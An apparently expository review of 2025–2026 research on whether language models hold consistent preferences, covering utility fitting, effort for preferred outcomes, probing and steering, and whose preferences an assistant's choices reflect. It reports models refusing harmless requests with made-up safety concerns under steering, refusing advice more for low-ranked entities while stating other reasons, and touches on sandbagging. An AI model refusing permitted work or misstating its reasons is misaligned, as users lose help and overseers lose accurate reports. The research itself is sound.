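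A utility function that fits choices between pairs can fail on larger sets and mislead us about the chooser's values. The guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake always takes the smaller of two slices. A study of pairs would find no cycles in her choices, and a utility function that ranks smaller slices higher would predict every held-out choice. But it would also predict that she takes the smallest of three slices, when she takes the middle one. An observer might also conclude that she likes having little cake, though she is only being polite.

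Buchanan and Foster also tested the effect of adding a third portfolio. Because it is worse than both of the others, it should make no difference to the choice between them, but it often changed the odds considerably. A score of 0.5 on this test corresponds to a threefold change, for example from even odds to three to one. The changes mostly affected how strongly a model favoured a portfolio, not which of the two it favoured, so they would rarely reverse a choice unless the two were nearly equal.

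The scores should be interpreted carefully because they also depend on how decisive a model is. If a third option changes two models' utilities by the same amount, the odds change more in the model whose internal scores respond more strongly to utility. The three models that responded most weakly had three of the four best results. Buchanan and Foster found the same pattern when they trained versions of Llama to respond more or less strongly. The model scored 0.95 on this test with the strength set to 1 and 0.50 with it set to 4.

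Across all twelve models, the correlation between the scores for sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the menu is only about 0.24, which gives only modest support to the paper's suggestion that the two are closely related. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, treated identical portfolios very unequally but largely ignored the third option, while Gemma 2 did the reverse.

This test also differs from the decoy experiments with bees and birds, where the third option was typically clearly worse than only one of the other two. Here the third portfolio is worse than both, so it doesn't make either look better relative to the other. To look for a decoy effect in a language model, we could add a portfolio that is worse than one of the two on both return and risk, but worse than the other on only one of these. We would have to rotate all three through every position, or the model's tendency to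 favor certain labels could be mistaken for a decoy effect.

### Where the consistency could come from

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely than those of smaller ones. They suspect this is because developers train large models on much of the same text. People who write about asteroids and poverty mostly agree on which outcomes are worse, and a model that has learned to continue their writing will tend to rank those outcomes the same way. Because imitating a consistent ranking also produces consistent answers, the coherence of a model's answers is weak evidence against imitation.

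A model that imitates people could still have values, because people learn much of what they value from others. But we could also test the model by asking which outcome it would prefer and, separately, which one most people would prefer. If the answers always matched, we would learn nothing more from the first question than from the second. The cases in which the two answers differ would be the most informative, as with patients and their relatives.

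Training models to answer in particular ways can also produce consistency directly. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.00009 and 0.0046 when they tested them on new portfolios. The training also penalised the model for favouring a letter and for changing its odds when a worse portfolio was added. An earlier round of training without these penalties produced the right attitudes to risk, but the models scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on the test with the third portfolio, compared with 0.95 and 0.80 after the fuller training. So developers can train a preference and the ability to ignore irrelevant features at least partly separately, and they can make a model equally consistent in whichever preference they choose.

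Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with broader questions, training another copy of Llama 3.1 (8B) to answer like a simulated assembly of citizens. The training raised its agreement with the assembly from 73 to 91 per cent. A utility fitted after such training partly describes what the trainers asked for. The trained disposition may still count as a "preference", but its consistency isn't evidence that it arose on its own.

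A language model has no use for a kayak, so its answer to whether it would rather receive a kayak or a horse depends on how it treats the question. It may in effect answer for a typical person, for the user, or for a character in a story. As long as every question has the same form, any of these readings could produce steady answers and a good fit. Andrews recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. That is sensible for a test of coherence, but someone who wants to know what the model itself prefers also has to show that its answers in the chosen role reveal this.

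## Do a language model's consistent choices predict what it does elsewhere?

If Clara would rather raise money for lifeboats than for a donkey sanctuary, we expect this to affect more than how she answers when asked to choose. She will probably train harder for a sponsored run for the lifeboats. She may also recommend them to a friend with money to give, and decline to collect for the donkeys. If her preference showed only when she was asked about it, we would wonder whether she wanted the lifeboats to have the money or just thought "lifeboats" was the better answer.

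Held-out accuracy can't show whether a language model's choices predict what it does elsewhere, because the held-out questions have the same form as those used for fitting. Researchers have therefore looked for effects on how well models perform tasks, what they advise and what they refuse to do.

### Writing for a prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, write better when good writing would bring about an outcome they prefer. Each model first chose between outcomes presented in pairs. Each outcome saved a number of people of a certain religion or country, saved a number of animals of a certain species, or put a political policy into effect. Zhou and Ackerman used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to these choices, separately for each model and each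 kind of outcome. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other models judged which piece was better. They received each pair in both orders, without the sponsor's promise.

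If models work harder for what they prefer, judges should usually pick the piece with the preferred outcome. Excluding ties, they picked it 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie.

Zhou and Ackerman ran several other comparisons to find out why. The table gives the share of wins for the first piece in each comparison, again without ties.

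| First piece against second piece | Average | Range across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 47.9 to 53.8% |
| Exhortation to try hard against no exhortation | 76.8% | 61.8 to 84.0% |
| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 54.4 to 74.4% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 29.9 to 46.9% |
| Preferred outcome against a children's hospital project | 48.6% | 45.3 to 50.7% |

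Both prompts promised a healthcare project at a children's hospital, but only one told the model to try hard. The judges rated the pieces written with that instruction higher, which shows that they could recognise better work and that the models weren't already writing as well as they could. Yet the hospital pieces written without the instruction did as well as pieces for the outcomes the models preferred most, and those pieces also had room to improve.

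Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes. Even after the researchers excluded refusals, the models wrote worse pieces for these outcomes than when no outcome was at stake, so they did sometimes respond to what the sponsor would fund. Preferred outcomes were no more effective at improving essays when the models could reason before writing, or when the gap in utility between outcomes was larger. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

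The exhortation is less informative about motives than its large effect suggests. It is an instruction to produce a certain kind of essay, and a model that follows instructions will comply whether or not it wants anything. So this control shows that an instruction can improve the work, but not whether any reward could. The harmful outcomes are better evidence about motives, because there the outcome itself affected the work. But they compare something bad with nothing, whereas most of the main experiment compares something good with something better, since every outcome except the policies saved at least one life.

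### Advice and refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied five advanced models, which they did not name. Each model compared all 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities to which someone might donate. The researchers turned the answers into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in a single list, and the two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92.

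In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to give money to. All five models' recommendations closely matched the preferences they had stated, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The preferences predict something outside the original test, but the new question is very close to the old one. A model that answers both "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" by considering which entity does more good will give the same answer twice. The result still matters, because someone who asks for advice may think she is getting a neutral assessment when the model is passing on its own ranking.

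The models' rankings also predicted their refusals, a behaviour further from the original question. To get answers, Slama and colleagues had made the models begin their replies by agreeing to help. Without this opening, the models often declined to advise, and all five declined more often when the pair included entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). Three of the models also gave different reasons depending on the entities involved. If a refusal involved one of their favourите entities, they nearly always said the decision was a personal one for the user. If it involved one of their least favourite, they gave that reason only 51 to 61 per cent of the time, and often said instead that they had to stay neutral.

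Nobody had asked the models whether they wanted to answer, so this pattern is better evidence of a disposition that affects behaviour. But a model that has learned to be careful with divisive organisations might both rank them low and avoid discussing them, so its refusals may not come from dislike.

The researchers then had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages from a test called BoolQ. Each prompt said that correct answers would help a user win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, a third showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. The differences were below one percentage point. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for its least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

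Refusals on these questions were just as mixed. One model refused more often when the money would go to an entity it ranked low, another when it would go to one it ranked high, and two never refused. Sometimes a model's stated reason was that answering would be cheating, but its pattern of refusals suggested that the real reason was which entity would get the money.

Preferences had no significant effect on longer tasks either, which included 16 computer-security challenges and 53 problems that required tools such as web search. But the researchers used only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, with five attempts at each task, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. The Institute adds in its own summary that Slama and colleagues did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

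### Why a preferred outcome might not improve the work

A critic could explain these results in at least four ways. The explanations overlap, but they suggest different experiments.

| Explanation | What we could try next |
|---|---|
| The ranking isn't a motive for anything | Let the model give up something else it has chosen in order to bring the outcome about |
| The model doesn't believe the offer | Let it see the promised results of earlier rounds before it works again |
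| Its effort doesn't respond to rewards | Let it decide which job to do, or when to stop working |
| The ranking is about what to endorse | Compare its advice about an outcome with what it does when it can act on the outcome itself |

The model may not have believed the prompts, since no real sponsor would pay to save 1,000 lives because a program wrote a good essay. The harmful outcomes are evidence against this explanation, because they appeared in similar prompts and did change the writing. They don't rule it out, because a model may react to a description of something harmful without believing that it will happen, just as an actor may read a hateful speech badly even though he knows it is only a play.

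The third explanation would account for the results even if models had strong preferences. Developers reward models for good work whoever benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this training may outweigh the influence of preferences. Similarly, a good surgeon operates as carefully on a stranger as on a friend, even though she hopes more for her friend's recovery. The exhortation doesn't refute this explanation, because a model could work harder when urged to without ever adjusting its effort to who benefits.

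If the rankings are about what to endorse, they should predict advice well and performance badly, which is roughly what the two studies found. A food critic can likewise rank fifty restaurants consistently when she isn't hungry. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that the preferences may be associations learned from training data rather than goals the model pursues. This explanation seems to me to need the fewest extra assumptions, although the surgeon's case shows why finding no effect on effort can't establish it.

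Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. That conclusion is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly work harder for its own ends. But a model that ranks people by religion or nationality could do harm just by giving advice that follows that ranking.

### Tasks a model would rather do

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) argue that models behave as if they have motivation. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (8B), how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, on a scale up to 100. The models gave similar ratings when asked again. In separate sessions, the models chose which of two tasks to do, and were given each choice twice. When a model chose the same task both times, its rating for that task was on average 12 points higher than its rating for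 the other.

Higher ratings also went with better overall performance, as judged by another model, with a correlation of 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for ratings given afterwards. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed the reward, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Repetitive tasks, such as counting from one to a billion, tended to get low ratings, and a model that rates the counting task low may simply be predicting that it will do it badly. Consistent with this, the ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with a combined measure of how capable and unafraid the models said they were.

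The choice experiment also didn't show whether a model does a task better after choosing it. The models expected to carry out the task they picked, but the researchers stopped them as soon as they had named it.

Some of the other experiments kept the task fixed and added a sentence before it. A promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task. Telling models that their effort would make no difference led to worse work, but that sentence ended by saying there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction. Sentences meant to encourage the models had mixed effects on quality. The best evidence against Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion is that models wrote longer answers when they stood to lose money. This shows that a stated consequence can change how much a model writes, but not that the size of the effect depends on how much the model prefers to keep the money.

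The self-reports are also sometimes hard to take literally. The models' answers indicated high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a language model can't do. Survey respondents expected humans to be keen on this and language models not to be. The answers may therefore reflect how people write about volunteering more than what the models would do.

Anthropic tested the task preferences of its own model, Claude Opus 4, by asking it to choose between pairs of tasks. It reported the results in the Claude 4 system card, a 2025 document about the models' abilities and safety. The strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. The model also showed weaker preferences for being free to write anything over doing a set task, and for easier tasks over harder ones, but no measurable preference for one topic over another.

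The aversion to harmful tasks is the easiest of these preferences to check elsewhere, because a model that has it should also refuse such tasks when users request them. But developers train models to refuse, so that training may produce both the choices and the refusals. A preference for free writing has no such obvious source. We could test whether it matters elsewhere by letting a model finish a dull job early and seeing whether it uses the spare time to write.

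### Changing the choice from inside

All these studies compare one behaviour with another. If the same internal state produces both, researchers might be able to find and change it. Mazeika and colleagues had only decoded fitted utilities from a model's internal activity.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, took the next step with two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They let each model choose which of two tasks to complete and fitted utilities to the choices. Then they showed it one task at a time and recorded the long list of numbers, x, that one layer of its network passes on to the next. A linear probe estimates the task's utility as

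w · x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. A computer finds the weights that make the estimates match the fitted utilities best.

For new tasks, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The probe might only have learned to recognise kinds of task that the model often chooses, such as maths problems. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained it on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

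They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When they told the model in a prompt that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's estimates for tasks about cheese shifted in step with the model's choices. The probe normally scored replies to harmless requests above replies to harmful ones, but this order reversed when another prompt gave Gemma an evil character. The order did not reverse for a similar probe that read the same conversations through a separate text-analysis program. In Qwen, the gap between the scores shrank but did not reverse.

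To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma, which means they added a multiple of w to its internal activity while it read one task and subtracted the same amount while it read the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the task with the added weights about 99 per cent of the time. When they swapped the signs, it chose that task about 1 per cent of the time. Adding a random list of numbers of the same size had no effect.

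The steering methods tested had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe's predictions were better there than in Gemma. Qwen's network design may require a different kind of steering, or the probe may have detected something that correlates with Qwen's preferences but doesn't drive its choices.

Steering also changed what Gemma refused. Adding w throughout the prompt raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from zero to 65 per cent. Subtracting w made it refuse some harmless requests, citing made-up safety concerns. This goes beyond the correlations that Slama and colleagues found between preferences and refusals, because here one intervention changed both.

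We should be careful about calling w a preference. It might represent something like "go ahead with this", which would affect choices and refusals whether or not the model liked the task. Gilg and colleagues give evidence against one version of this idea, that w just makes the model obey its assigned character. They could steer the evil character into choosing harmless tasks. And when they added a lot of w, Gemma sometimes turned down ordinary work as beneath it, which we wouldn't expect if w were a signal to comply. They also found other directions that predicted preferences, so w isn't the only candidate.

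Anthropic's researchers have used similar methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gilg and colleagues, the researchers identified directions for 171 emotion concepts and showed that these directions affect what the model writes. Neither study shows that a model feels anything, and Gilg and colleagues say their experiments don't test for consciousness or welfare.

Probes could help to explain why preferred outcomes didn't improve the essays. Researchers could train a probe on a model's choices between outcomes, then use it to estimate how much the model values the outcome in the sponsor's offer while it considers that offer. If the estimate is no higher for saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with no prize, the model probably didn't represent the offer as valuable. If it is much higher but the essay is no better, the model ranks the outcome highly without working for it. The researchers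 could then steer the model to raise the estimate while it reads the offer. If this improved the essay and steering in a random direction didn't, that would be evidence that the value the model assigns to an outcome can affect its effort.

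## When an AI assistant chooses for a user, whose preferences does the choice show?

Farid asks an AI assistant to book him a flight to Lisbon. It can choose a direct flight for £180 or one with a change in Madrid for £120, and it books the direct one. The assistant is choosing for someone else, like a relative deciding for a patient. But it also follows instructions from the company that developed it, often while playing a character with its own name and manner. The booking could show the preferences of Farid, the assistant, the company or the character.

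### Four explanations of one booking

| Whose preference | Why it favours the direct flight | How to change the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Farid's, as the model represents him | He wrote that he hates changing planes | Have him write that he doesn't mind |
| The character's | The model is playing a travel agent who puts comfort first | Have it play a bargain hunter |
| The developer's | The developer's instructions say to avoid connections | Delete that instruction |
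| The model's own | It favours direct flights whoever it books for | Leave out the remark, the character and the instruction |

If Farid's remark, the character or the instruction explains the booking, removing it should make the assistant switch to the cheaper flight. If the model itself favours direct flights, it should still book one when all three are missing. We would also have to swap the order of the flights, in case the assistant just picks the first one listed. Changing one thing at a time may have no effect when several reasons support the same choice, as with Priya's lunch order for her colleague.

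The developer's preferences are the hardest to separate from the model's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes giving a model clear rules from cultivating its judgement. We can delete a rule from a prompt, but not a tendency the developer trained into the model. If the assistant still prefers direct flights when the prompt is empty, that preference may come from the developer and also be the model's own, just as a child's manners come from her parents and become hers.

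### What would the traveller pay?

To book what Farid would want, an assistant has to weigh his comfort against his money. Some systems do this by asking a language model how much a user would pay for various options, then fitting a utility function to the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers.

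Six models received short descriptions of people's preferences and answered two kinds of question. For one, they had to state the most the person would pay for an item, such as a flight. For the other, they were given two offers, each an item with a price, and had to say how much to add to the second price to make the person indifferent between them. A negative answer meant the second offer had to become cheaper.

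Ford and colleagues assume that an offer's utility is the value of the item minus its price. If item x costs p and item y costs q, the answer to the second question should then be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a model estimates that Farid would pay at most $400 for flight x, which costs $300, and at most $480 for flight y, which costs $360. He would gain $100 from x and $120 from y, so y is better by $20. If the model also estimates that y would have to be $15 cheaper to match x, that makes x better by $15. The two estimates differ by $35 and lead to different choices of flight.

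The researchers asked each question 15 times in separate conversations and averaged the answers to reduce the effect of random variation. For each model and each description of a person, they then chose the item values that best fit the averages. The table shows the remaining error (the square root of the average squared gap) as a percentage of the average price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
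|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 |

There were nine descriptions, three for each kind of item. For all nine descriptions, five models gave answers that departed from every possible utility function by more than chance could explain. Qwen's answers did so for only four, though its error for hotels was the largest. Its answers probably varied so much between conversations that the test couldn't distinguish inconsistency from noise.

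The two kinds of question often gave different results. Depending on the model, the difference was larger than chance would explain for 42 to 88 per cent of 48 pairs of offers. For between one and six of those pairs, the model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question, so the kind of question would have determined what an assistant booked.

The errors for flights were only about $8 to $18, which would rarely matter unless two offers were nearly equal. The errors for hotels were larger, but the hotel questions were designed differently, so the gap doesn't show that models are worse with hotels. Subtracting the price from the value also ignores budgets. Someone with only $300 might pay at most $300 for either of two rooms and still prefer one of them. People answer such questions inconsistently too, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'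 answers, so we can't tell whether a human travel agent would do better.

Still, the results make it risky to speak of "Farid's utility, as the model represents it" as if there were one such thing, since the value a model attributes to him depends on the question. Even if its answers were perfectly consistent, the model could be attributing preferences to Farid that he doesn't have, and we would have to ask him to find out.

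### The cost of a wrong decision

The assistant might also have chosen the direct flight because it thought Farid would probably miss a connection, or because it considered a missed connection very costly. Ella's ticket for rain raised the same problem. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, try to solve it by asking a model for its beliefs separately. They used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants:

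1. They gave the model a patient's details and asked how likely the illness was.
2. In a separate question, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.
3. They calculated which costs for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained its decisions, given the probabilities it had reported.

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At a probability of 0.6 it should diagnose, and at 0.1 it should rule the illness out. The method allows for some randomness by assuming that a lower expected loss makes a decision more likely, not certain. It can recover only the ratios between the losses.

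Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what costs they would use and checked how often each set of costs led to the decisions the models had made.

| Model | Decisions that match the costs it reported | Decisions that match the costs fitted to them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

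The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these same decisions. In some tasks they were also easy to fit, because models deferred almost every time. But the reported costs did badly even without this comparison. Those reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three decisions at random.

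In their reports, all the models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. They may have been describing what a careful doctor is supposed to think. If so, their reports, unlike their decisions, show the values of the character they were playing.

The researchers then told the models which costs to use and recalculated the costs from the new decisions. If the decisions had reflected only the user's instructions, the recalculated costs would have matched the instructed ones. They usually moved closer, but some fell short and others overshot. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction 12.5 per cent of the time with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. A user who tells an assistant exactly what she cares about may therefore still get choices that reflect something else.

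Telling a model the true probability of illness also changed its implied costs. The model deferred less often, as if deferring had a higher cost, though the prompt contained no new information about costs. The changes suggested for Farid's prompt could have similar side effects. For example, deleting the instruction about connections might also affect how much weight the assistant gives his remark.

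### Changing the role, the wording or the language

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tested several models on a game about dividing money. Player A offers Player B a share. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has nothing to gain by being generous. The researchers asked models either to advise Player A or to play as A.

As an adviser, Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1 per cent, but it offered about 45 per cent when it played Player A. Mistral Small 3.1 also recommended about 1 per cent. It offered about 16 per cent when addressed directly as a player, and about 44 per cent when given a description of two players and then asked to be Player A. Several other models also offered more as players than they recommended as advisers. But OLMo 2 stayed near half in every version, and Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

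Llama chooses like Sen's party guest, who takes the plain chair herself but leads her elderly friend to the comfortable one. An adviser has a duty to her client that someone playing for herself doesn't have. So when an assistant recommends the selfish option, we can't conclude that it would choose the same way for itself.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as currency trading. Player A became a trader offering a discount to an institutional buyer, and the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. The mathematics is the same, but the disguise may change more than the framing, because someone who would share a windfall with a stranger has little reason to give a bank half price. The disguise also seems to have kept models from recognising the game. Without it, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by citing what people commonly accept, so some of the models' apparent generosity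 may come from descriptions of these experiments in their training data.

The researchers then had models play 60 fictional people with different jobs, ages and home towns. The persona accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but for less than 6 per cent in each of the other six models. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45 per cent and explained that this fitted her professional values. The persona apparently affected Mistral's explanation more than its offer.

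Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a larger effect of personas on consistency. Wen had OpenAI's o1-mini divide budgets between two products as a basic assistant, a biotechnology expert or an economist. The average CCEI was 0.916 for the basic assistant, 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist. Wen concludes that specialisation makes choices less rational, but the specialists' GARP violations were more severe and hardly more frequent. Over 100 sets of 25 rounds, the basic assistant had 99 violations, the biotechnology expert 88 and the economist 100.

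Someone who follows a consistent rule can also get a very low score. Suppose an expert takes price as a sign of quality and always spends her whole budget on the more expensive product. If one product costs eight times as much as the other and the prices then swap, her CCEI is 0.125. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the personas followed a rule like this or just chose badly.

Another reason for caution about Wen's comparison is that the table gives GPT's average CCEI in an earlier experiment as 0.873, while Andrews reports that it was above 0.997. In that experiment, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that changing the wording of the choices affected the model's consistency, but giving it a different age or gender made little difference.

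The language of a conversation also matters. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. Another copy of Claude marked which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, each reply expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

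Claude's replies expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is. Replies also varied by model, with Opus 4.7 more cautious and more likely to criticise a user's work, and Sonnet 4.6 warmer and more deferential.

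These differences were small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four main dimensions captured only 15 per cent of the variation in values. As The Decoder points out, Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, was one of the models under study, and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that it labelled some languages differently. If the differences are real, the developer's stated intentions don't fully explain them, because the constitution doesn't say how Claude's values should vary between languages. Written intentions leave other gaps too. When Anthropic gave twelve models from several developers scenarios that set one value against another, the models resolved the conflict differently in many cases.

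### Does the preference belong to the model or the character?

Cook and colleagues write that language models don't want anything, because they aren't sentient. If so, the preferences shown by an assistant's choice can't be its own. But this argument assumes that only a sentient being can want something. Interpretationists reject that assumption because they think a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it makes sense of its behaviour.

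In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald apply this view to an objection about names. If a language model only passes on human writing, as a library does, then "Lisbon" in its replies can refer to Lisbon because people used the name first. This account has more difficulty explaining how a model can invent a name for something new. If the model has beliefs and intentions, it can name things as we do. Lederman and Mahowald stress that even very simple creatures could have such attitudes, and that they make no claim about consciousness.

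Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman call their version of the view objective interpretationism. They argue that a system has desires if desires are part of the best theory of its behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist because they are part of the best theory of the geological evidence. They therefore reject the idea that a chatbot has only "as if" desires.

The best theory of Farid's assistant might be that it wants him to have a comfortable journey. That would explain the booking and also lead us to expect that, if the direct flight sold out, the assistant would look for a short connection at a reasonable hour. An assistant that only follows a rule about direct flights might instead stop and report that there were none.

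We still have to decide what has the desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated town in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues used a language model to run the inhabitants. One inhabitant's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and without that goal it would be hard to explain why she had so many conversations that led to one. The same model also ran her neighbours, who didn't start with this goal, so the desire seems to belong to the character rather than the model.

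Other patterns are better attributed to the model than to the character it plays. Most of the models in the Federal Reserve experiment offered similar shares under 60 different personas, and it is simpler to attribute one tendency to each model than the same tendency to 60 characters. Gemma 3's offers depended much more on the persona, so the characters explain more of its behaviour. An interpretationist can accept both conclusions, because whether a preference belongs to the model or the character may vary between models and between preferences. But a pattern can persist across characters without being a preference. For example, a model may favour the first option on a list whatever character it plays.

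Critics doubt that chatbots behave coherently enough to have beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Ben Levinstein consider the possibility that a language model represents the world but behaves in too disorganised a way to have them. The inconsistent prices that Ford and colleagues found give this worry some support but don't establish it, because the questions were about what someone else would pay. A person who wants to help a friend can also give inconsistent estimates of what a hotel room is worth to that friend.

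Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, denies that ChatGPT-4o has emotions, or beliefs and desires of the typical human kind. An interpretationist can agree that a chatbot's desires would be very different from ours. So they disagree partly about how much a state can differ from a human desire and still count as a desire. Hausman and Guala disagree about preferences in much the same way.

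A harder problem for interpretationists is that two theories may explain the same behaviour equally well. "The character wants to help Farid" and "the model wants to play a helpful character" both predict that the assistant will choose the direct flight. We could try to distinguish them by telling the model to play a travel agent who earns a commission on expensive tickets and doesn't care about her customers. If the model only wants to play its part well, it should recommend the £180 flight even after Farid says he would rather save the money. If it warns him about the commission instead, it is still concerned for him in the new role, though its developer may have trained it to give such warnings.
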